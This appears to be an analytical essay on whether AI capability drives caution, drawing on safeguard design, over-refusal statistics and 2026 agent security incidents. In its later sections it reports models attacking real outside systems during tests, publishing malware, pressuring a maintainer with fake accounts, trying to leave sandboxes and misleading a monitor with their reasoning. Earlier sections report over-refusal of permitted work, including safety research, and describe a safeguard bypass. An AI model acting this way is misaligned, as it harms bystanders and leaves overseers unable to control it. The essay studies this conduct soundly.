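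Anthropic estimated that the hidden limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic, but the secrecy caused an outcry. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, quotes AI researchers who called it appalling and accused the company of secret sabotage. Users can go elsewhere after a refusal, but they may rely on an answer if they don't know it was deliberately weakened. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* likewise treats the visible filters as frustrating but legitimate, and the hidden limits as the damaging part.

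Within two days Anthropic apologised and replaced the hidden limits with a classifier that openly falls back to an Opus model. Willison welcomed the change but wanted the company to drop the whole category.

The episode is good evidence that reputation affects how companies restrict their models. It is weaker evidence that reputation changes how strict they are, because Anthropic kept the restriction and changed only its form. The episode also shows that "safety" can cover several motives. Anthropic said it did not want to speed up developers who might lack adequate safeguards. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75*, critics suspected that the company did not want to help its competitors. Either motive could have led to the same rule, so the rule is not evidence of which mattered more.

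### What outsiders measured

The figure of under 5% is an average over all sessions, and people doing technical work were blocked far more often. Digital Applied (2026) cites the system card's finding that 20.9% of Fable 5's attempts on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks for agents, triggered a safeguard and fell back to Opus 4.8 partway through. On *Agents' Last Exam*, another benchmark for agents, Fable 5 refused about 35% of tasks.

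Neither figure measures how often models over-refuse ordinary users, because agent benchmarks contain much more difficult technical work than everyday chats. The result can also depend on whether the tester uses the API, where a block produces a refusal, or the chat service, where the same block produces a slightly weaker answer.

Some of the mistakenly blocked requests were hard to call borderline. Silicon Canals reported that Fable 5 could not explain what a prion is (a misfolded protein that causes disease) without falling back to the weaker model. Futurism quoted the research firm SemiAnalysis complaining that the filters flagged its programming work on running AI models efficiently. The title of Understanding AI's article, *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, fairly describes the product these users encountered, though not the model inside it.

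Users could easily mistake the effect of a separate classifier for a change in the model itself. The blogger paddo (2026) recounts in *The Cage Is in the Table Now* that many people thought Fable 5 had become less intelligent when it returned in July after a suspension. An outside benchmarking firm then found that the model was the same and that a classifier was passing the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8.

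For the next version, Anthropic reported that Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, and attributed the gap in a footnote to the cyber safeguards. The tasks were not about cybersecurity, as paddo points out. This comparison measures the safeguards' effect more cleanly than a comparison between two releases, because Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards.

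### Fewer blocks as the models improved

The number of blocks mostly went down over the following months. If capability alone determined strictness, each new Fable should have blocked more than the last.

On August 7 Anthropic released a new biology classifier for Fable 5 that cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in the company's tests. Anthropic had rewritten the rules for what to block, asked experts to comment on them, and retrained the classifier on new examples. Users could ask about symptoms and laboratory results with far fewer interruptions. Questions about virology, toxicology and the design of molecules still went to a weaker model, by then Opus 5.

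Anthropic argues that work in these fields remains hard to divide into safe and dangerous. Scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, by isolating the parts of a snake venom that make blood pressure crash. A classifier given only a request to isolate those parts has little information for judging whether the request is dangerous. It can much more easily tell a question about a blood test from one about a toxin, and most of the improvement came from easier questions like these.

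Fable 5.1 followed on September 1. Its system card attributes a "wider safety margin" in cybersecurity to the model's greater abilities, so here Anthropic gave the reason that the view predicts. Mythos 5.1 succeeded in 98% of 250 attempts to turn known crashes in the Firefox browser into working attacks, compared with 88% for Mythos 5 and 52% for Opus 5.

Yet Anthropic also reports that Fable 5.1's classifiers made fewer mistaken blocks than Fable 5's had at launch. Part of the drop came from a looser rule that lets Fable 5.1 look for vulnerabilities in source code. It still may not look for them in compiled programs, the form in which most software is distributed, because attackers are more likely than defenders to lack the source code. But the classifiers also interfered less with plainly defensive work, such as fixing a known flaw, which Anthropic had never meant to block.

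The comparison with weaker models of the same period fits the view better. On a sample of purely defensive coding work, Fable 5.1's classifiers blocked more than those of Opus 5 or Sonnet 5. Switching to the stronger Fable 5.1 would therefore have meant more blocks for an Opus 5 user but fewer for a Fable 5 user.

Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, reports that Fable 5.2, released on November 9, set off about 55% fewer blocks than Fable 5.1 in early testing. Cybersecurity blocks fell by about 60% and biology blocks by about 40%. If the biology figures can be combined across releases, for every 100 biology fallbacks at the June launch, there were 15 in August and 9 in November.

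The model had meanwhile become more capable. Mythos 5.2 found 89.6% of 1,829 previously published software vulnerabilities, compared with 81.3% for Opus 5.5 without safeguards. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes results from a biology exercise in which graders estimated that reproducing the participants' work without Mythos 5.2 would have taken 15 working days. The figure for Opus 5.5 was 8.4 days.

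Anthropic states that the safeguards are as robust as before. If so, the classifiers have become better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, but a count of blocks alone is not enough to confirm this. Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic that the model does not cross the company's higher biology threshold, but complains that nobody outside the company can tell what result would have crossed it. Each company judges at each release how much stricter to become as its models improve.

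### OpenAI, Google and open models

OpenAI also restricts its models by subject and checks who some of its users are. Security Point Break (2026) describes how OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme gives verified defenders more permissive access for approved work. OpenAI was already restricting models by subject before Fable. When it released ChatGPT agent in July 2025, it added a classifier to pick out conversations about biology and a second model to check them for dangerous content. According to the agent's system card, OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe harm, but was taking precautions in case it could.

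Google also ties safeguards to capability. Its Frontier Safety Framework sets "critical capability levels" in areas such as cybersecurity and biological weapons, and calls for stronger protections when a model reaches one. The framework is not evidence of how often Google's strongest models block harmless requests.

Developers who publish a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, cannot use this method. Anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without a classifier and can often remove its trained refusals too. Developers can instead keep the weights of their strongest models private, leave dangerous material out of the training data, or test how dangerous a model would be without its safeguards. Before OpenAI released its open gpt-oss models in August 2025, it trained a version to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity, and judged that even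 this version fell short of its threshold for high risk.

Open models also limit what a classifier on a closed model can achieve. Anthropic says it wants to stop Fable from finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models cannot find, but let it find the rest, because defenders need to find them too. As other models catch up, this rule should permit more requests. A company that follows it may be strictest just after it takes the lead, then relax its restrictions while its own models improve.

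### The export-control order

The clearest case of government pressure began on June 12, three days after Fable 5's launch. The US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not check users' nationality quickly enough, so it suspended both models for everyone.

The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), their method made the model identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code demonstrating how to exploit one. Anthropic ran the same test on weaker models, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. These models found the same vulnerabilities, and all of them could write the same demonstration.

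By Anthropic's account, then, the bypass gave attackers nothing they could not get elsewhere. In the formula, this means *c* − *c*′ was close to zero, so there was little reason to block the request. Anthropic still worked with the government to train a new classifier, which blocked the method in more than 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

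Behaviour did change afterwards, because of a new classifier and not a change to the model, and Anthropic gave the events around the order as its reason. Anthropic does not say that the new classifier was a condition for lifting the order, and the company might have fixed a publicised bypass anyway. But the sequence is hard to explain as only an effort to prevent serious misuse, given what Anthropic found when it tested the weaker models.

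The order cannot explain why Fable 5 was already so strict on June 9. Softer government influence might explain some of that strictness. Since April, Anthropic had been working with several agencies that were preparing a separate executive order on AI and security, which the president issued on June 2.

### Lawsuits and regulators

Legal liability is a common explanation for cautious chatbots, and the suits against OpenAI over suicides are the best evidence for it. In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide sued the company over their son's conversations with ChatGPT. Seven more suits followed in November, several also over suicides.

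In September 2025 OpenAI introduced parental controls for ChatGPT and announced that it would pass conversations with signs of acute distress to a reasoning model. In October its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" to be careful about mental health, and he did not give the law as a reason. The timing suggests that the first suit contributed, but the same deaths drew heavy press coverage, so the effect of liability cannot be separated from that of reputation or real concern for users.

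Capability played little part in this case. The first suit was about GPT-4o, which was no longer OpenAI's strongest model when the parents sued. The remedy also passed sensitive conversations to a more capable model, the opposite of Fable's fallback. That makes sense if the main danger is that a model will misjudge a vulnerable person, rather than that it has too much knowledge.

The later legal actions have had less time to affect models. California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, after the company's agents had broken into another company's systems during a test. The state alleges that OpenAI built its AI without adequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported that month. The suit might influence future models, but it can't explain any caution in models released before it.

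The Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, confirmed in October 2026 that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. According to CBS News, the agency wanted documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Anthropic warned in its stock-market filing that the investigation could bring significant costs and lead to changes in how it designs its models.

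Companies that sell shares have to tell investors what might go wrong, and they tend to list every risk they can think of, so such a warning is not evidence of a change. Two weeks after the filing, Anthropic released Fable 5.2, which blocked less than half as many requests as its predecessor. If the subpoenas were making Anthropic more cautious, the effect was too small to show in the number of blocks.

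### What liability leaves unexplained

Fable 5 does not fit well with the idea that fear of lawsuits is the main cause of caution. If it were, the strongest models should be strictest on the subjects that have led to lawsuits. Fable 5's new classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology, chemistry, distillation and AI development, but the best-known suits against a chatbot company were about suicide. Anthropic reported that some of the model's responses about suicide were worse than those of earlier models. The company dealt with most of the problem by changing Claude.ai's system prompt, which API users do not get by default.

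Liability also does not explain why Anthropic gave one group of customers the same model with fewer safeguards, because a security firm can misuse a model or lose control of it, and the damage from Mythos 5 could be very large. Vetting customers makes sense as a way to reduce misuse, although it would also help Anthropic defend itself in court.

Defenders of the liability explanation can reply that a company's silence about legal motives proves little, because admitting that it changed a product over a lawsuit could help the next person who sues. Lawyers may also influence a product before anyone sues. With these replies, the explanation remains possible but becomes difficult to test, because it no longer predicts when a company will become stricter or on which subjects.

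The aim of preventing serious misuse better explains the choice of subjects. It also explains the fallback to a model that can do less harm and the exemption for vetted users. It does not explain the new classifier in July, and it only partly explains the limits on AI development. This explanation also comes largely from Anthropic, which benefits from being seen as careful and as having a model powerful enough to need such care.

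### Customers who want answers

Mistaken blocks can also lose a company customers, because people who pay for the strongest model do not want answers from the second strongest and can switch to a competitor. Andrej Karpathy, a researcher who had just joined Anthropic, called Fable 5's safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch". Anthropic promised at the launch to reduce mistaken blocks as quickly as it could, and repeated the promise in later updates.

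OpenAI faced the same pressure. Only about seven weeks after the first suit, Altman conceded in the post about making ChatGPT restrictive that the restrictions had made it less useful and enjoyable for many people without mental health problems. He also announced that OpenAI would relax them.

Commercial pressure helps to explain why the companies worked on reducing mistaken blocks, though nobody has directly measured how many customers either company lost, and better classifiers would have reduced these blocks even without complaints. The pressure also gives the companies a reason to find safe ways to sell the restricted abilities. Claude Security, a product that scans a company's own code for flaws, lets business customers benefit from Mythos without direct access to it. Anthropic had also expanded its two verification programmes by the time it released Fable 5.2, and invited organisations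 in cybersecurity and biomedical research to apply. The programmes are less help to students and independent researchers, who may have no organisation to apply through and must use the model with the public safeguards.

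## Whether an agent that recognises a risk stops or asks a person

A safety classifier can block a request at the start, but an agent that begins the task makes hundreds of smaller decisions that nobody reviews individually. If a better understanding of danger makes models more careful, more capable agents should pause, ask or decline more often when a mistake would be serious. If capability makes models hold back less, more capable agents should find more ways to carry on. If training rewards set the level of caution, agents' behaviour should depend on whether developers rewarded finishing the task or checking with someone first. Company safeguards matter less here, because they were switched off in the incidents that provide the best evidence.

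### What each choice costs the user

Suppose a company asks an agent to free up space on a server by deleting old files, and the agent finds a folder of old backups. It can delete them, or stop and leave the server full. It can ask for clarification, such as whether "old files" includes backups, or for approval of a specific list of deletions. It can also report a concern, such as that the backups contain customers' passwords and anyone in the company can open them.

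Deleting the files does the user no harm if the agent is right, but it may destroy the only copy of something if the agent is wrong. Asking a question takes a few minutes of someone's attention, but it can delay the job overnight if the user has gone home and the agent waits for a reply. Stopping leaves the job undone. A report to the person in charge does little harm, but a mistaken one sent elsewhere can do a lot of damage.

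Let *p* be the probability that the planned action is wrong, *L* the loss if it is, and *q* the cost of asking. If the person knows the answer, asking is the better choice when

*p* > *q* / *L*.

If asking a person takes five minutes and a mistake would take ten minutes to undo, the agent should ask only when it is more likely to be wrong than right. If the mistake would destroy 100 hours of work, it should ask whenever the chance of error is above about 1 in 1,200.

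A more capable agent makes fewer mistakes in ordinary work, so it should ask fewer questions there. Before an irreversible action, even a small doubt can justify a question. The total number of questions is therefore a poor measure of caution, since an agent could ask half as often as its predecessor and still be more careful about irreversible actions.

Agents can also stop when they should continue. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four leading models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI laboratory. They confirmed no instances of sabotage, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Opus 4.5 often refused to do the research. Claude Mythos Preview refused 18% of safety-research tasks, compared with 12% for the weaker Opus 4.6, according to figures from Anthropic's Mythos Preview system card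 listed by Failure First, an AI safety website.

### How often Claude asks

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) has the largest set of figures on asking in real use, covering late 2025 and early 2026. Anthropic had Claude sort about 500,000 Claude Code sessions by how complex the user's goal was. Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex goals as on the simplest. Users also interrupted more often on complex goals, but the increase was smaller. According to Cosmic, a software company, Claude asked a question in 16.4% of turns on the most complex goals, and users interrupted in 7.1%.

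These figures suggest that Claude has some sense of when it is unsure. But a complex task is not necessarily a risky one, and most of the questions were not about risk. Claude most often stopped to offer the user a choice between approaches (35% of stops). Another 13% of stops were to clarify a vague request, and only 11% were to get approval or confirmation before acting. Anthropic also warns that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions, and that product features may explain some of its behaviour.

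The study compares tasks, not models, so it can't show whether stronger models ask people more or less often. It does show that agents are working alone for longer. The longest 0.1% of turns in Claude Code grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. The increase was smooth across model releases, so Anthropic thinks that users' growing trust and more ambitious projects explain part of it.

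Experienced users also approve fewer actions individually, with people who had used Claude Code for 750 sessions letting it run without manual approval in more than 40% of sessions, compared with about 20% for new users. But the experienced users interrupted it in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users, so many of them were still paying attention. Among outside developers' agents, a person had some involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex. People therefore supervise agents least on the tasks where agents are most likely to need supervision, which makes it more important that an agent stops by itself.

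Only 0.8% of the actions in Anthropic's sample of outside agents appeared irreversible. An agent that usually asks sensible questions could therefore handle these actions badly with little effect on its average performance, even though they matter most.

Some products now put a classifier between the agent and the person. Cursor, a programming tool, has a mode in which a classifier reviews the agent's actions and explains any block to the agent, which can then try a narrower action. The company says this mode interrupts the user at least once in about 7% of chats. A drop in requests for approval may therefore come from the product rather than the model. AM-Bench similarly found that the software around an agent affected its questions more than the choice of model did.

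### Answering when a question was due

A simpler test is whether models ask for clarification when a request makes no sense as written. In *A Cross-Model Study of Over-Compliance in Large Language Models*, Harish Gupta gave 400 flawed prompts to one model each from OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic. Some prompts left out necessary information, and others were ambiguous, contradictory or nonsensical. Each model responded to every prompt under two system prompts, one of which encouraged clarification, giving 3,200 replies.

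The models gave substantive answers to between 58.0% and 98.8% of the prompts where they should have asked for clarification, refused or deferred to someone else. The instruction to clarify reduced this rate only for GPT-4.1-mini. Unlike the other models, Claude Haiku 4.5 refused one ambiguous prompt after another when Gupta sent them all in a single conversation, which included its earlier refusals. When each prompt had its own conversation, the run of refusals disappeared, but the tendency to answer too readily remained.

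The study is good evidence that models often answer without asking for clarification, but not that capability makes this worse. GPT-4.1-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 are both small compared with their makers' other models, and the study did not compare models of different sizes within a family. A written answer to a vague question is also much easier to undo than an agent's action.

### Tests that reached real systems

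The most serious evidence comes from security exercises in 2026. In July the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve hidden data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the model ran without the public product's safeguards. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and acted against real people and organisations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and used fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) states that no real-world harm resulted.

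A configuration error left the exercise with no apparent solution, and AISI told Cyber Daily that this had pushed the models towards more extreme attempts. The testers had also not told the models to avoid manipulating people. They had not realised that models with safety training would need that instruction.

In September Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in its own tests. The models were told they had no internet access, but another configuration error had left them connected. Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. Claude Opus 4.7 broke into a real company's website because the company had nearly the same name as the fictional target. An internal research model attacked unrelated systems after its assigned target shut down. An early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to give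 up, but the command for ending the task did not work. It tried to give up seven more times before the run ended, and in that time it also broke into an outside system.

No human took part while Anthropic's exercises were running, so the incidents are better evidence of whether a model will stop than of whether it would ask a person. They are also unusual because each model had instructions to attack something, and Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use. Still, the models had many opportunities to notice that they were affecting strangers, and most of them carried on.

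### Calling an act harmful and doing it anyway

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) at AISI then tested whether better information would have stopped Mythos 5. They took the summary of earlier work that the model relied on shortly before it submitted the malicious code, and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise, or that the model was on the real internet. In some runs, the model continued its task while another program simulated the results, so that nothing reached the internet. In others, the researchers asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of the exercise.

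With about four additions, Mythos 5 described the attack as harmful and outside the exercise more often than not. But its behaviour did not change, and even with all 16 additions it continued the attack in all 25 runs.

When the researchers also added a section telling Mythos 5 not to attack, it continued in only three of 25 runs. That is still a poor result for such a clear order, but the model responded far more to the instruction than to the facts that should have made it unnecessary.

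Opus 4.8, Opus 5, Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked, they said that doing so would harm real people. Opus 5.5 did not attack. The size of the gap between the models' answers and their actions depended on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap only in Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

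A model's answer to a question may not reflect what it considered while working. The models' written reasoning mentioned harm to real people or systems in only 11% to 57% of the runs in which they attacked, depending on the model. In the other runs, they apparently did not consider it. A model that can recognise a risk may therefore not look for it, just as models that can estimate their own chance of being right often write their guesses as facts.

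Anthropic found a similar gap when it showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the evidence from the model's incident, one piece at a time and without the surrounding history. The copies judged that 79% of the evidence came from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly treated new evidence as real after only 1% of its actions.

At one point Anthropic asked the model for the probability that its target was real, and it said 5%. When Anthropic asked why it was going ahead anyway, it lowered the figure to 1% or 2%. By the rule *p* > *q* / *L*, even a 1% chance of attacking a stranger is a good reason to check first, since the only possible loss from checking is an unfinished exercise. In all the cases where the model admitted some chance of harm and Anthropic challenged it, it went back to being certain 56% of the time and stopped or scaled back 7% of the time.

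The model's reasoning also misled one of Anthropic's automated monitors. The monitor flagged about 1% of the model's actions when it could read the reasoning, which described the surroundings as simulated, and about 50% when it could not. A supervisor who relies on an agent's own account of a risk may be misled in the same way.

### Why the models carried on

Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training rewarded Mythos 5 for finishing tasks and so favoured reasoning towards whatever conclusion let the work continue. They listed 15 kinds of bad argument that models gave about the maintainer, all supporting the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. For example, Mythos 5 often pointed out that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers keep such a file. Mythos 5 used these bad arguments more often than less capable Claude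 models did, so a lack of reasoning ability is not a good explanation. The researchers had no detailed information about how the models were trained, so their evidence on rewards is indirect.

Anthropic examined the training and found mixed evidence. Roughly 2% to 4% of training episodes contained mild forms of biased reasoning, such as a model arguing that a forbidden shortcut was technically allowed. If the rewards had favoured such reasoning, it should have become more common as reinforcement learning went on, but it did not. However, Anthropic had deliberately trained a version of Opus 4.8 to exploit flaws in its training tasks, and this version attacked an outside company in 38% of runs in a separate simulation. None of the ordinary Claude models did so. Anthropic did not find a single cause for what Mythos 5 had done.

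A replay of the research model's run gives some further support to the explanation based on rewards. Anthropic added an instruction that the model could end a broken task without penalty, and the model then always quit within four turns of losing its target. Around the later point where it had considered whether the internet was real, it quit within ten turns only 40% of the time. So some of the recklessness came from having no accepted way to stop, which a developer can fix without changing the model.

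Instructions that describe a simulation are another possible cause. A model that has just read that it has no internet access has some reason to think that a website is fake. This doesn't fully excuse Mythos 5, which often went ahead despite signs that the target was real. Anthropic added such signs just as the model was about to commit to its plan. They raised the share of runs in which it said the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead in about 45% of runs with or without them. Only a line stating outright that the system was live on the public internet stopped the original plan completely. Even then, the model looked for a simulated way to do the same thing in 22% of runs.

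In 89% of its answers, Opus 4.7 said that the company it was attacking was real, but in 75% it also said that it had permission. When Anthropic asked who had given that permission, the model always answered that nobody had. In replays of the attack, it raised ownership or authorisation unprompted only 1.5% of the time.

Opus 4.7 acted against the website in about two thirds of replays, with or without more evidence that the company was real. A notice on the site that access was not permitted cut the rate to 23%, and almost all the remaining actions were limited to reading information. A firmer note from the operator cut the rate to zero. For this model, a developer could prevent most of the harm by stating clearly which systems are off limits.

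Such instructions can become less effective as a task goes on. During Mythos 5's run, Anthropic inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped 90% of the time if the reminder came immediately before its next action, but only 40% of the time if it had taken three more turns in between. An agent may work for thousands of turns after reading its instructions, so a test that puts the warning just before the dangerous step will make it look more obedient than it is.

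No single explanation covers every case. Opus 4.7 had identified its target as real, so a belief that it was in a simulation can't explain what it did. Mythos 5's stated justification was mostly that no one real was involved, not that it had permission. Pressure to finish the task fits more of the incidents, though it is the hardest explanation to test from outside the company. Three of Anthropic's four models had got stuck on their assigned targets before they turned to outside systems.

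### Newer models

Both organisations then tested a range of models in new simulated scenarios. Järviniemi and colleagues wrote 100 security exercises in which the model had already failed several times, and recorded how often it tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise. Anthropic ran a similar test, counting any severely harmful act, such as faking an identity or breaking into an outside system. Anthropic also set ordinary programming and data tasks that a model could not finish without breaking out of its sandbox, the closed environment it was supposed to stay in.

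| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code (AISI) | Severely harmful act in a security exercise (Anthropic) | Tried to leave its sandbox (Anthropic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | not tested | 21% | 56% |
| Opus 4.7 | not tested | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 60% | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | not tested | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 1% | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | 33% | 0% |
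| Opus 5.5 | 0% | not tested | not tested |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | not tested | not tested |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | not tested | not tested |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | not tested | not tested |

OpenAI's models did worse with each release, perhaps partly because a stronger model can overcome obstacles that stop a weaker one. When GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 did not complete an attack, they mostly cited practical difficulties in their reasoning. GPT-5.5's score of zero is therefore weak evidence of restraint. When the later OpenAI models held back, it was mostly because they judged an attack harmful or outside the task, yet they attacked more often. GPT-6 Astra's result is hard to interpret because in 89% of runs it correctly stated that the results it was seeing were fabricated.

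Among Anthropic's models, attacks became more common up to Mythos 5 and then much rarer. Mythos 5.1 is stronger than Mythos 5 on most capability tests, but it tried to deliver malicious code in only 0.3% of AISI's runs, compared with 60% for Mythos 5, and never tried to leave its sandbox. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that capability itself makes agents reckless. However, the newer Claude models also suspected more often that their behaviour was being tested, so they may be less restrained in real work.

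Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did worse on Anthropic's test than on AISI's, acting harmfully in about a third of runs. Anthropic's test counts more kinds of act, and its automated tester tries to provoke bad behaviour. Both models acted harmfully only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated. Anthropic thinks more training on safe behaviour may explain some of the improvement since Mythos 5. In its experiments, such training reduced biased reasoning.

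The stronger model also did better in an earlier comparison. According to the system-card figures that Failure First lists, Mythos Preview took destructive actions in 0.8% of cases in a test on production systems, compared with 8.2% for Opus 4.6. Mythos 5, the next model in its class, had the worst record in both organisations' security exercises, so the earlier good result did not extend to another kind of dangerous action or to the next release.

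Models still rarely stop without being prompted. In July, Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* quoted Anthropic as saying that the behaviour it most wanted, recognising a real target and stopping, had occurred in only one of its first three incidents, the most recent. The model that stopped was the research model, and it backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of runs when Anthropic later replayed that moment. Mythos 5.1 did so in about 14%, and Opus 5 never did. These two models were continuing another model's work, which may have made them more likely to carry on. Even so, the research model's original stop looks more like luck than dependable behaviour.

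### Reports to outside authorities

An agent that recognises wrongdoing might also report it to someone other than its user. Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 describes test scenarios in which the model had evidence of serious wrongdoing, access to tools such as email, and instructions to take initiative. The model sometimes contacted regulators or journalists, and in one case it wrote to US authorities about apparently falsified clinical trials.

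Reporting a suspicion to outsiders is a form of escalation, but it can be as rash as carrying on. The agent may have seen only some of the documents, or someone may have planted them. Suppose that one company in 1,000 is committing fraud, and that an agent detects 99% of frauds but wrongly suspects 1% of honest companies. If it worked for 1,000 companies and reported every suspicion, it would make about one correct report and ten false ones. Each false report could start an investigation or ruin someone's reputation, and the agent could not take it back. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which sets out how the model should behave, therefore rules out unauthorised reports to outsiders for now. Claude can still raise the concern with the people it is working for or decline to continue, and either does much less harm if the suspicion is wrong.

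## Whether capability changes caution when training is held fixed

Mythos 5.1 attacked outsiders far less often than the less capable Mythos 5, while GPT-6 Astra did so far more often than the less capable GPT-5.5. Neither comparison isolates the effect of capability on caution, because a new release usually differs from the last one in size, data, rewards, written policies and safeguards all at once.

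Suppose a company's small model, with its old training, refuses 9% of harmless requests, and its large model, with new training, refuses 1%. Training explains the whole drop if the small model would also refuse 1% after the new training, and size explains it if the large model would refuse 1% even with the old training. The company trained neither model that way, so its two figures cannot show which explanation is right. Adding more releases does not help if size and training always change together.

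The best evidence comes from researchers who give the same training to models of different sizes. Comparing the models in a company's released family is not always a good substitute. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta tailored the mix of safety data to each model size, so the data could partly explain a difference in caution between the 8-billion and 405-billion-parameter models, or the lack of one in AbstentionBench.

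### Attacks on models of different sizes

In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) ran an early experiment of this kind at Anthropic. They recruited 324 people online to talk to models with 2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters and try to make them say harmful things. At each turn, the participant saw two replies and picked the more harmful one. A preference model trained on such choices scored the replies for harmlessness, and participants rated their own success from 0 to 4.

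Each model size was tested in four versions. The first had almost no guidance, and the second had a prompt containing 14 examples of good conversations. The third generated 16 replies and showed the attacker the two that the preference model scored as least harmful. The fourth was trained with RLHF. Across nearly 39,000 attacks, the RLHF models' harmlessness scores improved with size, while the other three versions' scores stayed about the same. This suggests that size alone did not make the models safer.

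The result is weaker than it looks because RLHF trained the models to raise the same kind of score that the researchers used to judge them. Each RLHF model was also trained with a preference model of its own size, so larger models had larger preference models. The attackers' ratings showed no clear trend with size for any version.

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) later tested many more sizes in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* and found a less regular pattern. They studied the Pythia models, which range from a few million to 12 billion parameters and were trained consistently across sizes, and Qwen2.5 models of up to 14 billion. They fine-tuned most of them to classify text, for example as spam or not spam, and then added short strings of text chosen to cause errors. On film reviews, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20%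 of the time against the largest. On spam, however, one Pythia model was easier to attack than another with less than a fiftieth as many parameters.

Size had a clearer effect once the researchers trained the models on examples of attacks. Larger models needed fewer examples to become equally robust, although each example took more computation. Sorting spam is very different from refusing a dangerous request, but the experiment supports the same reading as the RLHF result, that size helps a model learn a defence but does not reliably make it robust without that training.

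### The same refusals taught to 15 models

*Think Before Refusal* (Si, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests refusal more directly. The researchers fine-tuned each of 15 pretrained models, from seven families, on the same 1,800 ordinary instructions with answers and 200 harmful requests with refusals. In another version of the data, GPT-4 added a short explanation before each refusal.

The table compares the smallest and largest models in each family. The harmful requests come from XSTest and the harmless ones from the hard subset of OR-Bench.

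| Family and sizes (billions of parameters) | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests refused | Harmless requests refused, after training with explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1 (2, 7) | 10%, 2% | 32%, 36% | 17%, 25% |
| Gemma 2 (2, 9) | 17%, 4% | 29%, 36% | 27%, 28% |
| Llama 1 (7, 13) | 1%, 0% | 52%, 74% | 38%, 59% |
| Llama 2 (7, 70) | 2%, 0% | 26%, 54% | 20%, 32% |
| Llama 3 (8, 70) | 2%, 1% | 57%, 67% | 37%, 50% |
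| Llama 3.1 (8, 70) | 1%, 0% | 47%, 71% | 32%, 54% |
| Falcon (7, 40) | 5%, 1% | 39%, 75% | 18%, 49% |

With the same training, the larger model in every family was more cautious about both kinds of request. For harmless requests, this contradicts the view that more capable models refuse more selectively. The benchmark may account for part of the gap, because its hard prompts are ones that leading models of the time had refused. But the largest model also refused more of XSTest's harmless prompts than the smallest did in six of the seven families, by 3 to 11 percentage points.

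Results on XSTest suggest that the larger models were usually both stricter and better at telling harmful requests from safe ones. Discrimination, measured by *d′*, can be estimated for the four families in which neither model's rate of harmful answers rounds to zero. It rises with model size from 1.9 to 2.6 in Gemma 1, from 2.2 to 2.8 in Gemma 2 and from 2.1 to 2.9 in Falcon, and stays at about 2.9 in Llama 3. These estimates are rough, since 1% of the harmful prompts is only two prompts.

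The strictness probably arose because the 200 safety examples included no harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, so a model that learned more from each example may have learned to refuse too broadly. The explanations reduced over-refusal in every model in the table, and on XSTest they reduced it more in the largest model than in the smallest in six of seven families. On OR-Bench, the larger model still refuses more harmless requests in every family, although Si and colleagues conclude that larger models refuse fewer after this training.

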